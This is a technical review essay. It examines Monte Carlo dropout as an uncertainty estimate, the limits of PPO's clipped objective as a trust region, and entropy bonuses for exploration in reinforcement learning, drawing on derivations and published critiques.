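Gal and Ghahramani estimated the first term by drawing one random mask for each training example, as dropout training does. They approximated the second by a multiple of the squared weights, which is weight decay. So on their account, training a network with dropout and weight decay was approximate Bayesian inference.

To estimate the uncertainty, one runs the network T times on the same input, with a new dropout mask each time. The prediction is the mean of the T outputs, and its estimated variance is the variance of those outputs plus a constant 1/τ for the assumed noise in the data. Because 1/τ is the same for every input, only the variation between passes can distinguish a familiar input from an unfamiliar one.

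Gal and Ghahramani described a dropout network as "mathematically equivalent" to an approximation of a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a Bayesian model that assigns probabilities directly to functions, and the deep version stacks several. They stressed that the result needed no simplifying assumptions about how people use dropout and that it applied to networks already trained. A post office could send the addresses its network was unsure about to a human sorter, and a reinforcement-learning agent could use its uncertainty to decide when to explore.

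Their experiments were encouraging. One used about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, with networks of four or five hidden layers and 1,024 units in each. Far beyond the last measurement, standard dropout gave a senseless prediction with no indication of uncertainty. MC dropout's prediction was also senseless, but it came with a wide band of uncertainty. With a different activation function, however, the band was so narrow that they drew it at eight standard deviations instead of two to make it visible. MC dropout also beat earlier approximate Bayesian methods on standard regression tasks, with lower prediction error and higher probability assigned to the held-out data.

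### A spread that does not shrink with data

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) begins its criticism with a dataset in which every example is copied a thousand times. If the dropout rate and regularizer stay the same, the average loss is the same function of the weights as before, so its minimum is in the same place and the spread from dropout is the same. The spread would also be the same with a thousand times as many independent observations that had the same averages, although the posterior should then narrow a great deal. The paper calls this lemma "somewhat contrived". The result also depends on keeping the regularizer fixed, which a careful user would not do, because in Gal and Ghahramani's theory the weight decay coefficient should fall as the dataset grows.

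Their worked example closes that loophole. Take the linear model above with d units and use it to estimate a single number, the mean of some noisy observations whose average is ȳ. Add a weight decay penalty λΣθᵢ². By symmetry all the weights take the same value θ, and setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

θ = ȳ / (1 + p(d − 1) + λ/p).

(Osband and colleagues print λ/d for the last term, a slip that does not affect what follows.) The number of units that survive a mask has a binomial distribution, so the output has mean μ = dpθ and standard deviation σ = θ√(dp(1 − p)). Dividing one by the other gives

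σ = μ√((1 − p)/(dp)).

This ratio does not depend on θ, λ or the number of observations. With d = 100 and p = 0.5, the spread is always 10% of the mean. If the observations average about 10 and have a standard deviation of 1, the uncertainty about their mean should be about 0.3 after ten observations and about 0.0003 after ten million, but dropout gives a spread of about 1 in both cases.

Noise in the observations also has little effect on the dropout variance. Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, tested this with a 500-unit linear model on two datasets, each with 3,200 observations averaging 10. The observations had a standard deviation of 1 in one dataset and 10 in the other, so the correct variances for the estimated mean are about 0.0003 and 0.03. With half the units dropped, theory predicts a dropout variance of 0.199 for both datasets, and they measured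 0.214 and 0.249.

Verdoja and Kyrki also found that σ is proportional to μ, so dropout gives higher uncertainty for large values than for small ones, even if the data are equally good for both. They saw the same scaling in a nonlinear network trained on 32,000 noise-free examples, and report that it had spoiled uncertainty estimates in one of their own robotics projects. The uncertainty can also vanish if the last layer has a bias, a constant term that dropout does not affect. When they trained such a network on noisy data around a constant value, its weights went to zero and the bias alone produced the output, so the estimated uncertainty was zero. In the linear model, adding a bias has this effect regardless of the number of observations. Verdoja and Kyrki suggest restricting dropout to the inner layers when outputs vary widely.

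Osband and colleagues tested a small nonlinear network with two hidden layers of 20 units, which could in principle behave better than these toy models. As they trained it on more data, the spread of its predictions under dropout did not converge, but the spread across networks trained on resampled versions of the data did.

### Thompson sampling and the cost of a fixed spread

Too wide a spread does more harm when a program acts on it than when a person only glances at it. A program acts on it in Thompson sampling, one of the uses that Gal and Ghahramani recommended. In this method, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, an agent draws one sample from its posterior before each decision and takes the action that would be best if the sample were true. The posterior is wide at first, so the samples vary and the agent tries many different actions. As evidence accumulates, the posterior narrows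 and the agent settles on the best action without being told when to stop exploring.

An agent chooses between two slot machines without knowing which is better. One pays out 1 with probability ½ and the other with probability ½ + ε. The agent's regret after T plays is the reward it has lost, on average, by not always choosing the better machine, so each play on the worse one adds ε. With a reasonable posterior, Thompson sampling keeps regret to roughly the logarithm of T, and plays on the worse machine become very rare.

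Osband and colleagues prove that with a fixed dropout rate the regret grows in proportion to T. Let the agent estimate each machine's payout with its own d units, and draw a fresh mask before each play. With probability (1 − p)^d, the mask switches off every unit that estimates the better machine, and the estimate for that machine is then zero. Payouts are never negative, so neither are the learned weights, and the estimate for the worse machine is zero or more. The worse machine therefore wins or ties, and if a fair coin settles ties, the agent chooses it at least half the time. The masks take no account of what the agent has seen, so this holds at every play however much it has learned. The total regret is at least

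ε(1 − p)^d T / 2,

which is linear in T. The published proof has p^d in place of (1 − p)^d, which would be correct only if p were the probability of dropping a unit.

The bound is too small to matter for large models, since (1 − p)^d is about 10⁻³⁰ for 100 units and p = 0.5, but it covers only the rarest kind of mistake. Suppose the machines pay with probabilities 0.50 and 0.55. After millions of plays the average estimates are almost exactly right, but individual draws still have standard deviations of 10% of those averages, or about 0.050 and 0.055. The difference between two draws averages 0.05 with a standard deviation of about 0.074, so the agent picks the worse machine about one time in four, indefinitely. In the same paper, dropout agents also failed on larger exploration problems, even after tuning.

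### Whether there is a posterior to approximate

Other criticism concerns the mathematics of the Bayesian reading. Two versions of dropout are easy to confuse here. In ordinary dropout, called Bernoulli dropout, each unit is either on or off. Gaussian dropout instead multiplies each unit's output by a random number with mean 1. In 2015, Durk Kingma and colleagues gave Gaussian dropout its own Bayesian interpretation, with a different prior.

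That prior has density C/|w| for a weight w and is improper, meaning its total probability is infinite. An improper prior can still yield a valid posterior if the data are informative enough, but *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2017) shows that this one generally does not. If the data are at all compatible with w = 0, their likelihood stays above some positive number r in a small interval around zero. The integral of the likelihood times the prior over that interval is then at least the integral of rC/|w|, which is infinite, so there is no valid posterior to approximate and the spread does not have its usual meaning. This objection does not apply to Gal and Ghahramani, who used a proper Gaussian prior.

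*Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) describes a different problem with Bernoulli dropout. For a given matrix M, there are only finitely many masks, so q puts all its probability on finitely many points. The true posterior is continuous and gives probability zero to any single point. The KL divergence that the method is supposed to minimize depends on the ratio of the two, so it is undefined. Gaussian dropout has the same problem when a row of weights shares one random number.

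Gal and Ghahramani had anticipated this problem and suggested replacing each point with a very narrow Gaussian. The 2018 paper makes this repair rigorous. As the Gaussians narrow, the KL divergence tends to infinity, but subtracting a constant that does not depend on M leaves a finite limit. The gradients of this limit are the ones dropout training already used, so no code has to change. It remains uncertain whether minimizing the new quantity gives a good approximation to the posterior. Ghahramani co-wrote both critiques as well as the original paper with Gal.

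*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) describes MC dropout as a mainstream "free lunch" in medical imaging. Its test case was a model with ten weights, fitted to noisy data from a known function. Dropout switches each weight on or off, so the dropout posterior contained only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible models. The true model was not among them and therefore had probability zero. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to the dropout posterior was infinite, compared with between 0.8 and 4.3 for ordinary Gaussian approximations.

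The zero probability is not a serious objection by itself, because any finite collection of models, even a large sample from the exact posterior, will almost surely miss a true model whose weights can take any value. The more serious objection is that training chooses only one set of ten weights, and the other 1,023 models are copies of it with some weights set to zero, regardless of which alternatives are plausible given the data. Le Folgoc and colleagues point out that the masks in effect come from a prior that the data never update. This also explains why the ratio in the linear model is constant.

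### The defence: tuning, and cheap gains

Gal himself gave the main reply, with Hron and Kendall, in *Concrete Dropout* (2017). They agree that a fixed dropout rate causes trouble and call it a "degeneracy". With the rate fixed, a network can reduce the spread of its predictions only by shrinking its weights, and it cannot shrink them far without ruining the predictions. In their view, the theory always required users to fit the dropout rate to the data, and the rate should fall to zero as the amount of data grows without limit. Researchers had previously fitted the rate by training at several rates and comparing the results on held-out data. That takes too much computation for large models, and it is impossible for an agent whose dataset grows as it acts.

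Concrete dropout learns the dropout rate by gradient descent. To give the rate a gradient, it replaces the on-off switches with numbers that vary smoothly with the rate but are nearly always close to 0 or 1. The objective includes a reward for the entropy of the masks, which is highest at a rate of 0.5. This reward is divided by the number of examples, so it matters less as the dataset grows, and fitting the data then pushes the rate down. Gal and colleagues tested the method on points scattered around a straight line. With 10 points the learned rates were close to 0.5, and with 10,000 they were between 0.2 and 0.4. The epistemic spread fell as the data increased.

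This answers the claim that dropout can never respond to the amount of data, but it is less clear whether dropout responds by the right amount. A thousandfold increase in data should narrow the uncertainty about a mean by a factor of about 32. In the linear formula, lowering the dropout rate from 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4 narrows the spread by a factor of only 1.2 to 2. The formula is a rough guide at best for a network with three hidden layers, where the weights can also adjust. Osband and colleagues accept that learned rates improve the approximation but note that nothing guarantees how fast it improves or how close it gets to exact inference. Researchers are still studying how to tune the rate. *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes the method's estimates as less well calibrated than those of ensembles, largely because they depend heavily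 on the dropout rate, and recommends search algorithms for finding a good rate.

MC dropout also has a practical defence, since it often beats doing nothing. The best evidence is a large comparison by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained classifiers on images, text and advertising data, then tested them on inputs increasingly different from the training data. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. They measured calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives a probability of 80%, for example, it is right 80% of the time.

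Every method got worse as the distortion increased. Deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting points, did best overall. On the image tasks, MC dropout did worse than ensembles but consistently better than temperature scaling, a popular correction that rescales a single network's confidence using held-out data. On the advertising data, it did better than ensembles by one measure once the researchers had scrambled more than 60% of the categorical features. A version that needed less computation, because it applied dropout only before the last layer, did worse than the plain network on distorted images. In the researchers' simplest test, most methods made wrong predictions with high confidence on images of a completely unfamiliar kind.

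Ovadia and colleagues used ensembles of ten, though five networks gave most of the benefit. MC dropout needs only one trained network, so it can be a sensible choice for someone who cannot train five. However, the comparison scores the final probabilities, which can improve just because averaging many noisy predictions makes them less extreme. It does not test whether the spread of those predictions measures lack of data.

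### Tests against a known answer

Checking an uncertainty estimate requires problems where the correct uncertainty is known. *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) used a wavy function of one input, with no training data in the middle of its range, between −0.5 and 0.5. With 15, 50 and 150 training points, it compared MC dropout with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network whose weights were sampled from the posterior. The Gaussian process and the Bayesian network both gave uncertainty bands that were narrow near the data and wider in the gap and beyond the edges. The dropout band had nearly the same width everywhere. Adding more noise to the data widened it, contrary to what the linear model predicts, but the widening was even across the range. On a function of two inputs, dropout's spread also stayed the same across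 a hole in the data where its errors were large.

The three researchers then combined dropout networks trained from different random starting points, and the uncertainty band began to widen in the data gap, as it should. An ensemble without dropout came even closer to the Bayesian result. So the information about missing data came mostly from disagreement between separately trained networks, and the dropout masks added little.

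These tests are small. The one-input networks had two hidden layers of 32 units, and the dropout rate was 0.15 throughout. The Bayesian network used a different activation function. For the two-input function, the Gaussian process was trained on 500 points and the dropout network on 10,000, so that both would fit the training data about equally well. Djupskås and colleagues say that rejecting the method completely would take further experiments. Dropout does not always produce a flat band. Gal and Ghahramani's much larger Mauna Loa networks showed a wider band away from the data.

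Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues ran a much broader test in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (August 2026). They took the inputs from 13 real datasets and generated artificial targets from known priors, so that they could compute or sample the correct posterior. They tuned 17 methods separately for each of 312 conditions. MC dropout performed unremarkably. Its estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.50, not far above the 0.42 between the true quantities when epistemic uncertainty is defined as the posterior variance.

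In one experiment, Wizgall and colleagues trained models on white wines and used the epistemic estimate to pick out red ones. They scored each method by how often it rated a random red wine as more uncertain than a random white one, so guessing would score 0.5. MC dropout scored 0.937 and ranked ninth of 17. But red wines are chemically so far from white ones that measuring the distance to the training data scored 0.982. When the researchers compared only wines at matching distances, MC dropout fell to 0.528, little better than guessing. An ensemble did best with 0.666, and the two methods that had tracked the true uncertainty most closely in the main benchmark scored below 0.55. A method's score on unfamiliar data is therefore weak evidence for or against it. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) came to a similar view in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, where some methods ranked near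 the top on one common test and near the bottom on another.

The main benchmark is also limited because it scores only whether a method ranks inputs correctly, from least to most uncertain, within a single task. A method's score would not fall if its spread were ten times too wide everywhere, or if the spread stayed the same as the dataset grew.

### Use after the criticism

By 2026 specialists had largely stopped treating MC dropout as the best method available. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) says it is widely used because it is simple, but is now generally considered less well calibrated than ensembles and the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the trained weights. It also says that MC dropout underestimates epistemic uncertainty. This is compatible with the linear model, where the spread is far too wide once data are plentiful, because a spread that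 barely varies can still be too narrow where there are no data. In medical imaging, *Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) favours ensembles for chest disease, citing their better performance on unfamiliar data.

MC dropout is still in use. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey from July, treats it as one of five main families of methods. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026), from the same month, covers machine learning on photoplethysmography signals, the optical pulse measurements that smartwatches take. It recommends no single method, but presents MC dropout as a way to avoid training an ensemble and warns that results can be sensitive to the dropout rate.

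Some engineering papers repeat the 2015 interpretation with no such warning. *Deep Learning-Based Metamodeling of Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (March 2026) describes repeated passes with dropout as sampling from the posterior over functions. *Variational LSTM with Augmented Inputs* (April 2026) presents MC dropout as its measure of epistemic uncertainty and explains that such uncertainty typically decreases as more data become available. This is true of epistemic uncertainty, but the spread of predictions across dropout passes need not shrink with more data if the dropout rate is fixed.

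*Dual Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer Prognostication* (December 2025) predicts how a patient's disease will progress and reports the variance across dropout passes as epistemic uncertainty. Under this interpretation, a high variance suggests that the training data contain few patients like this one, so the clinician should treat the prediction with caution and perhaps order more tests. But if the variance behaves as it did for Verdoja and Kyrki, a high value could mean only that the predicted number is large. An unusual patient could also get as low a variance as a typical one, if it behaves as it did for Djupskås and colleagues. Developers can check for both problems before a clinic relies on the variance, by leaving one group of patients out of the training data and testing whether the variance rises for that group by more than the size of the predictions would explain.

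## Clipped policy updates as a limit on change (2015–2026)

Clipping is part of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that OpenAI researchers published in 2017 and that developers later used to train language models. PPO's users trusted clipping to keep each new policy close to the previous one, rather than to a fixed reference model. Claims about clipping are easier to test than claims about dropout, because a program can measure how far each update moved the policy, while nobody knows the correct uncertainty for most real data.

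### Why policy updates need a limit

In a policy-gradient method, an agent acts under its current policy and records the states, actions and rewards. It uses this record to estimate the advantage A of each action, which is how much more reward the action brings than the policy's usual behaviour in the same state. Training then makes actions with positive advantages more likely and actions with negative advantages less likely.

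The estimate is reliable only near the policy that gathered the data. Suppose a simulated robot walks faster when it leans slightly forward. Leaning then scores well in the data, but the data cover only the states that the current policy reached. A policy that leans much further may fall over, and the data contain nothing about how to get up.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, made this precise. Their surrogate objective L takes the old policy's expected total reward and adds the advantages of the new policy's actions, in the states that the old policy visited. It allows for the new policy's different actions but ignores the different states they lead to. At the old policy, L has exactly the right value and gradient, and its error can grow as the policies diverge. They proved that the new policy's true expected reward J satisfies

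J(new) ≥ L(new) − C × max KL(π_old‖π_new), with C = 4γA_max/(1 − γ)².

The maximum is over all states, A_max is the largest possible advantage in absolute value, and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. An update that increases the right-hand side cannot make the policy worse.

With a typical γ of 0.99, C is 39,600 × A_max, and such a large penalty allows only tiny steps. The practical algorithm, TRPO, instead maximizes L while keeping the average KL divergence below a limit δ, which defines the "trust region". TRPO computes a step, checks the divergence on the data, and shortens the step if the divergence is too large.

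The proof does not cover steps as large as those in the paper's robot experiments, where δ was 0.01. If the average divergence is 0.01, the divergence in some state is at least 0.01. With γ = 0.99, the bound then subtracts at least 396 × A_max, while the gain predicted by L is at most 100 × A_max. The evidence for TRPO therefore comes from experiments. TRPO trained simulated robots to swim, hop and walk, while a similar method with a fixed penalty coefficient in place of the KL limit failed to make the hopper or the walker move forward.

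### The clip and the original claim for it

TRPO's steps require information about the curvature of the KL divergence, which is expensive to compute for large networks. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the constraint with a change to the objective that ordinary gradient methods can handle. Write ρ for the probability ratio π_new(a|s)/π_old(a|s) of a recorded action. PPO maximizes the average of

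min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. The usual ε is 0.2, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose an action has an advantage of 1. As its ratio rises from 1 to 1.2, the objective rises with it. Above 1.2 the objective stays at 1.2, so the action contributes no gradient. If the ratio falls to 0.7, the objective is 0.7 and the gradient pushes the ratio back up. Clipping therefore applies only to changes that have already improved the objective.

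The 2017 paper claimed only that clipping "removes the incentive" for moving the ratio outside the range. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, clipping averaged 0.82. A KL penalty averaged 0.74 with an automatically adjusted coefficient and 0.72 with the best fixed one. With neither clipping nor a penalty, a very negative score on one task lowered the average to −0.39.

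Clipping does not bound the policy ratio or confine it to the clipping range, although some later papers describe it that way. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) calls clipping a "fixed, pointwise bound on the policy ratio", and according to *BandPO* (2026) it "confines" the ratio to the range.

### How the ratio leaves the range

Once an action with a positive advantage reaches a ratio of 1.3, above the clip limit of 1.2, its term in the objective has zero gradient and does not pull the ratio back. Updates for other actions can push the ratio higher because they change the same network weights. Suppose two actions have positive advantages, and raising one weight increases the log-probability of the first three times as fast as that of the second. The first ratio is then the cube of the second. When the first reaches 1.3, the second is only about 1.09, so it still has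 a gradient and training keeps raising the weight. By the time the second reaches 1.2, the first is at 1.73.

In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) proved more generally that if following the gradient for the whole batch also moves an already clipped ratio outwards, any sufficiently small step takes that ratio further out. They checked a million samples and found this condition in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task. Optimizers with momentum add to the problem because they keep moving in the direction of earlier gradients.

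The first gradient step of an update can also be too large. Every ratio equals 1 at that point, so clipping does not affect the step, and its size depends on the learning rate and the optimizer.

Clipping did not keep the ratios within the range its users expected. Wang and colleagues measured the ratios after each round of training on simulated robots. On three of the tasks, more than 30% were outside the range, and the largest ratios exceeded 4 on all tasks.

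They also proved that the KL divergence can be arbitrarily large even when the recorded action's ratio is in range. Suppose three actions have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the agent took the first. If the new probabilities are 0.5, 0.4999 and 0.0001, the first action's ratio is exactly 1, but the divergence from old to new is 1.78 nats. The divergence grows without limit as the third action's new probability approaches zero.

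Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, object that this is an extreme case with a single sample, while training uses large batches. Averaged over all the old policy's actions, |ρ − 1| is exactly twice the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute changes in probability), so keeping that average small would keep the policies close. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) similarly proves that if the ratio of every possible action stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, the KL divergence could not exceed −ln 0.8, or 0.223 nats. A bound on all the ratios would therefore create a trust region, but clipping does not enforce such a bound.

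### How much of PPO's advantage came from clipping

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) looked for the source of PPO's higher scores. OpenAI's standard PPO program contained nine "code-level optimizations" that the 2017 paper barely described or left out, such as rescaling the rewards, normalizing the observations, and lowering the learning rate during training. Most of them work equally well with other algorithms. The researchers compared PPO and TRPO, each with and without these optimizations, and a version of PPO with no clipping. Each score is the average reward of at least 80 trained agents.

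| Version | Limit on updates | Code-level optimizations | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | clipping | yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO-M | clipping | no | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO-NoClip | none | yes | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO | KL limit | no | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO+ | KL limit | yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

Standard PPO beat standard TRPO by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. Without the code-level optimizations, PPO was 56 points behind on Walker2d, 99 ahead on Hopper and 88 ahead on Humanoid. On this comparison, the optimizations account for all of PPO's lead on Walker2d, about four-fifths of it on Hopper and three-fifths on Humanoid. With similar optimizations, TRPO beat PPO by 224 points on Humanoid, though PPO stayed ahead on Walker2d. Tomar, Shani and colleagues (2020), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization*,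 found that TRPO consistently beat PPO in their own tests, with and without such optimizations.

Engstrom and colleagues also measured how far the policies moved on Humanoid. PPO, PPO-M and TRPO all kept the average KL divergence low compared with TRPO's limit of 0.07, but the largest ratios under both versions of PPO consistently exceeded the clipping limit. The divergence rose throughout training under PPO-M but peaked halfway and then fell under full PPO. Since both versions used the same clipped objective, the difference must come from full PPO's other features.

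They conclude that clipping is not necessary for high performance and that PPO-NoClip often matches PPO. The results for Hopper and Humanoid support this, but on Walker2d PPO-NoClip scored 13% lower than PPO, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap.

Wang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. When they removed clipping or widened the range to ε = 0.6, the largest ratios and KL divergences grew much bigger, and training failed on every task. A likely reason for the disagreement is the learning rate. Engstrom and colleagues tuned it separately for each version, and the best values for PPO-NoClip were four to eight times smaller than those for PPO. Wang and colleagues list a single learning rate for their robot tasks, and the 2017 comparison also kept the other settings fixed. Clipping may matter most when the learning rate is high enough to cause large steps. Taking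 smaller steps can provide much of the same protection, though on Walker2d it did not fully make up for removing clipping.

This supports a modest defence of clipping. Tomar and colleagues, who criticize it, say that it makes ratios less likely to leave the range but doesn't prevent them from doing so. That reduction is useful from a method that adds almost no computation. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* claimed no more for the clip itself, although its conclusion also credited PPO with the "stability and reliability" of trust-region methods.

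### Repairs that pull the ratio back

The simplest repair gives out-of-range actions a gradient that moves their ratios back towards the range. Wang and colleagues' "rollback" does this by reversing the slope of the objective outside the range. In the example with a ratio of 1.3, the slope changes from zero to −0.3A at their usual setting. The combined gradient from other actions can still outweigh the reversed slope, and their proof that every ratio stays in range requires the slope to be infinitely steep.

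Their full method, Truly PPO, measures KL divergence instead of the ratio and penalizes it only once it passes a threshold. It scored 25% higher than PPO on Walker2d and 15% higher on Hopper, but slightly lower on Swimmer. Staying close to the old policy is only a means to steady improvement, and a version with the KL threshold but no penalty kept divergences somewhat smaller on some tasks, yet earned less reward than Truly PPO on five of six.

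*Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) kept the clip but used a KL criterion to set the clipping range. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Smoothed Algorithm* (2020), Zhu and Rosendo replaced the flat part of the objective with a smooth curve. They reported better and more stable results than both PPO and the rollback version on difficult control tasks.

Xie and colleagues removed the clip altogether. Their method, SPO, maximizes the average of

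ρA − (|A|/2ε)(ρ − 1)².

For a positive advantage, this objective peaks at ρ = 1 + ε, where PPO's gradient becomes zero. At a ratio of 1.3 with ε = 0.2, its slope is −0.5A, so the action's own gradient reduces the ratio toward 1.2.

In tests on six simulated robot tasks with three-layer policy networks, PPO's largest batch average of |ρ − 1| during training was between 0.16 and 0.23 on four tasks but above 2,500 on the other two. With seven layers, it ranged from 113 to 4,019. SPO's average stayed below 0.2 on every task at both depths. SPO also earned more reward than PPO on all six tasks with seven layers, but PPO earned more on three of them with three layers.

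Clipping that seems adequate for a small network can therefore fail when a developer makes the network deeper and keeps the old settings. Xie and colleagues deliberately left the settings unchanged, so a lower learning rate might have prevented PPO's failure. The huge averages also show that recorded actions can misrepresent how much the policy changed overall. The average of |ρ − 1| over everything the old policy might do can never exceed 2, because it is twice the total variation distance between the old and new policies. A batch average in the thousands comes from enormous ratios on a few actions.

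### The wrong measure for rare tokens

This weakness is more serious in language models, which choose among many thousands of tokens, most with tiny probabilities. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. Its ratio is 100, far outside the range, so clipping blocks further learning from the change, although only about 1% of the total probability has moved. In the paper's second example, a token falls from 0.99 to 0.80. Its ratio is 0.808, inside the range, so clipping permits the change, although 19% of the total probability has moved. For a token that starts at 0.9, the upper limit has no effect, because 1.2 × 0.9 is 1.08 and a probability cannot exceed 1.

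The paper's method, DPPO, estimates the divergence between the two distributions directly and blocks updates when that estimate is too large. *BandPO* keeps limits on the ratio but makes them depend on the token's probability. Some developers raise the upper limit, mainly to preserve entropy.

*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes the underlying problem to sampling, because |ρ − 1| for a single token is a very noisy estimate of an average over all tokens. The same problem appears in flow-matching models, which generate images and other data by gradually transforming random noise. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) shows that two samples from the same pair of policies can get different clipping decisions just because their noise differed. Its method uses the exact KL divergence instead, which has a simple formula in these models.

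Replacing the measure leaves two problems. The first is that a rule like DPPO's has to decide both whether the policy has moved too far and whether the next update would move it further. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) points out that existing methods improved the first decision but still based the second on the sampled token's ratio. The second problem is that a rule that only sets gradients to zero does not pull the policy back. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) therefore combines a divergence measure with a smooth penalty like SPO's.

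KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when a few ratios become very large. *Trust Regions Sell, But Who's Buying?* (Trivedi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by clipping the square root of the ratio, which dampens extreme values. On Humanoid, this method kept improving over ten million steps, while PPO levelled off early. Ratios can still leave the clipping range as they can in PPO, because the method uses the same kind of flat objective, although the paper states that it "deterministically bounds" the ratio.

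### What developers add to the clip

Despite these repairs, *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) still describes PPO as the de facto choice for large-scale training because it takes little compute. GRPO, a popular PPO variant for language models, estimates advantages by comparing several answers to the same prompt and normally uses the same clip.

Careful users therefore also measure the KL divergence between successive policies. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization*, which trains groups of language-model agents with GRPO, lists this as an optional check and states that clipping alone gives no strict bound. Xie and colleagues mention that users also commonly lower the learning rate when the policy moves too far, or stop the current round of updates early once the divergence passes a threshold. Early stopping is weaker than TRPO's check because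 it acts only after a step has gone too far and normally does not undo that step.

Stable-Baselines3, an open-source reinforcement-learning library, offers a KL limit "because the clipping is not enough to prevent large update" (*Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo*). The limit is off by default, so users who keep the standard settings rely on the clip and the learning rate.

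## Entropy bonuses as a source of exploration in games and robotics (1991–2020)

"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" (2017), which introduced PPO, also suggested adding an entropy bonus to the clipped objective to ensure enough exploration. By then this was the usual reason for the bonus. A reinforcement-learning agent learns only from the actions it takes, so one that settles early on a mediocre strategy may never find a better one. The bonus is meant to keep the agent trying other actions.

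Write H(π(·|s)) for the entropy of the policy's action probabilities in state s, τ for the coefficient and γ for the discount factor. The objective is to maximize

E[Σ γᵗ(rₜ + τH(π(·|sₜ)))].

For a single decision among N actions, the entropy H(π) equals ln N minus the KL divergence from π to the uniform policy. An entropy bonus is therefore equivalent to a KL penalty toward the uniform policy. The policy that maximizes reward plus the bonus gives each action a probability proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is the action's reward and τ is the bonus coefficient. If two actions have rewards of 1 and 0.9, a coefficient of 0.1 makes this policy choose the better one 73% of the time. The formula does not depend on how often the agent has tried each action.

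### From local optima to exploration

*Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Williams and Peng, 1991) describes programs that searched for the maximum of a mathematical function. The programs sampled outputs at random and made the good ones more likely. The variant with an entropy term did especially well on tasks with a hierarchical structure. Williams explained in a 1992 paper that such modifications were made because these algorithms tended to get stuck at local optima.

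He compared the behaviour of the simplest algorithms to a random walk between two absorbing barriers. The walk drifts towards the better action, but a run of bad luck can carry it to the other end, where the policy always takes the worse action and never samples the better one again. Developers of language models later called a similar loss of variety entropy collapse. Two actions are enough to show how the bonus counters it. Let p be the probability of the better action, Δ its advantage in average reward, and z = ln(p/(1 − p)). The gradient of the objective with respect to z is

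p(1 − p)(Δ − τz).

If bad luck drives p down to 0.001, z is −6.9, and the bonus adds 6.9τ to the push back towards the better action. A program can compute this part of the gradient from the probabilities alone, so the correction does not depend on the agent trying the better action.

Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, brought the entropy bonus into deep reinforcement learning with A3C, an algorithm that trains one network from many copies of a game running in parallel. They wrote that the bonus "improved exploration by discouraging premature convergence to suboptimal deterministic policies". This combines Williams's concern about settling too early with a broader claim about exploration. They varied the learning rate and the number of parallel copies in their experiments, but reported no comparison without the bonus.

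A3C used an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01 on every Atari game, and its best version averaged 623% of a human score across 57 games. The game best known for requiring exploration is Montezuma's Revenge, where hundreds of moves can separate one reward from the next. A3C's three versions scored between 41 and 67 points on it, while DQN, an older algorithm with no entropy bonus, scored 50. The bonus did not enable A3C to find the distant rewards in this game.

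Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, made entropy a central part of the objective for simulated robots, which had to succeed "while acting as randomly as possible". They reported high scores and very similar results across random seeds. A follow-up, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), gives the purpose of the entropy term as "stability and exploration", but evidence for one of these benefits does not establish the other. *Diversity-Driven Exploration Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) separates them explicitly, saying that entropy regularization addresses premature convergence, while sparse or misleading rewards require a different method.

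### A chain that random actions cannot solve

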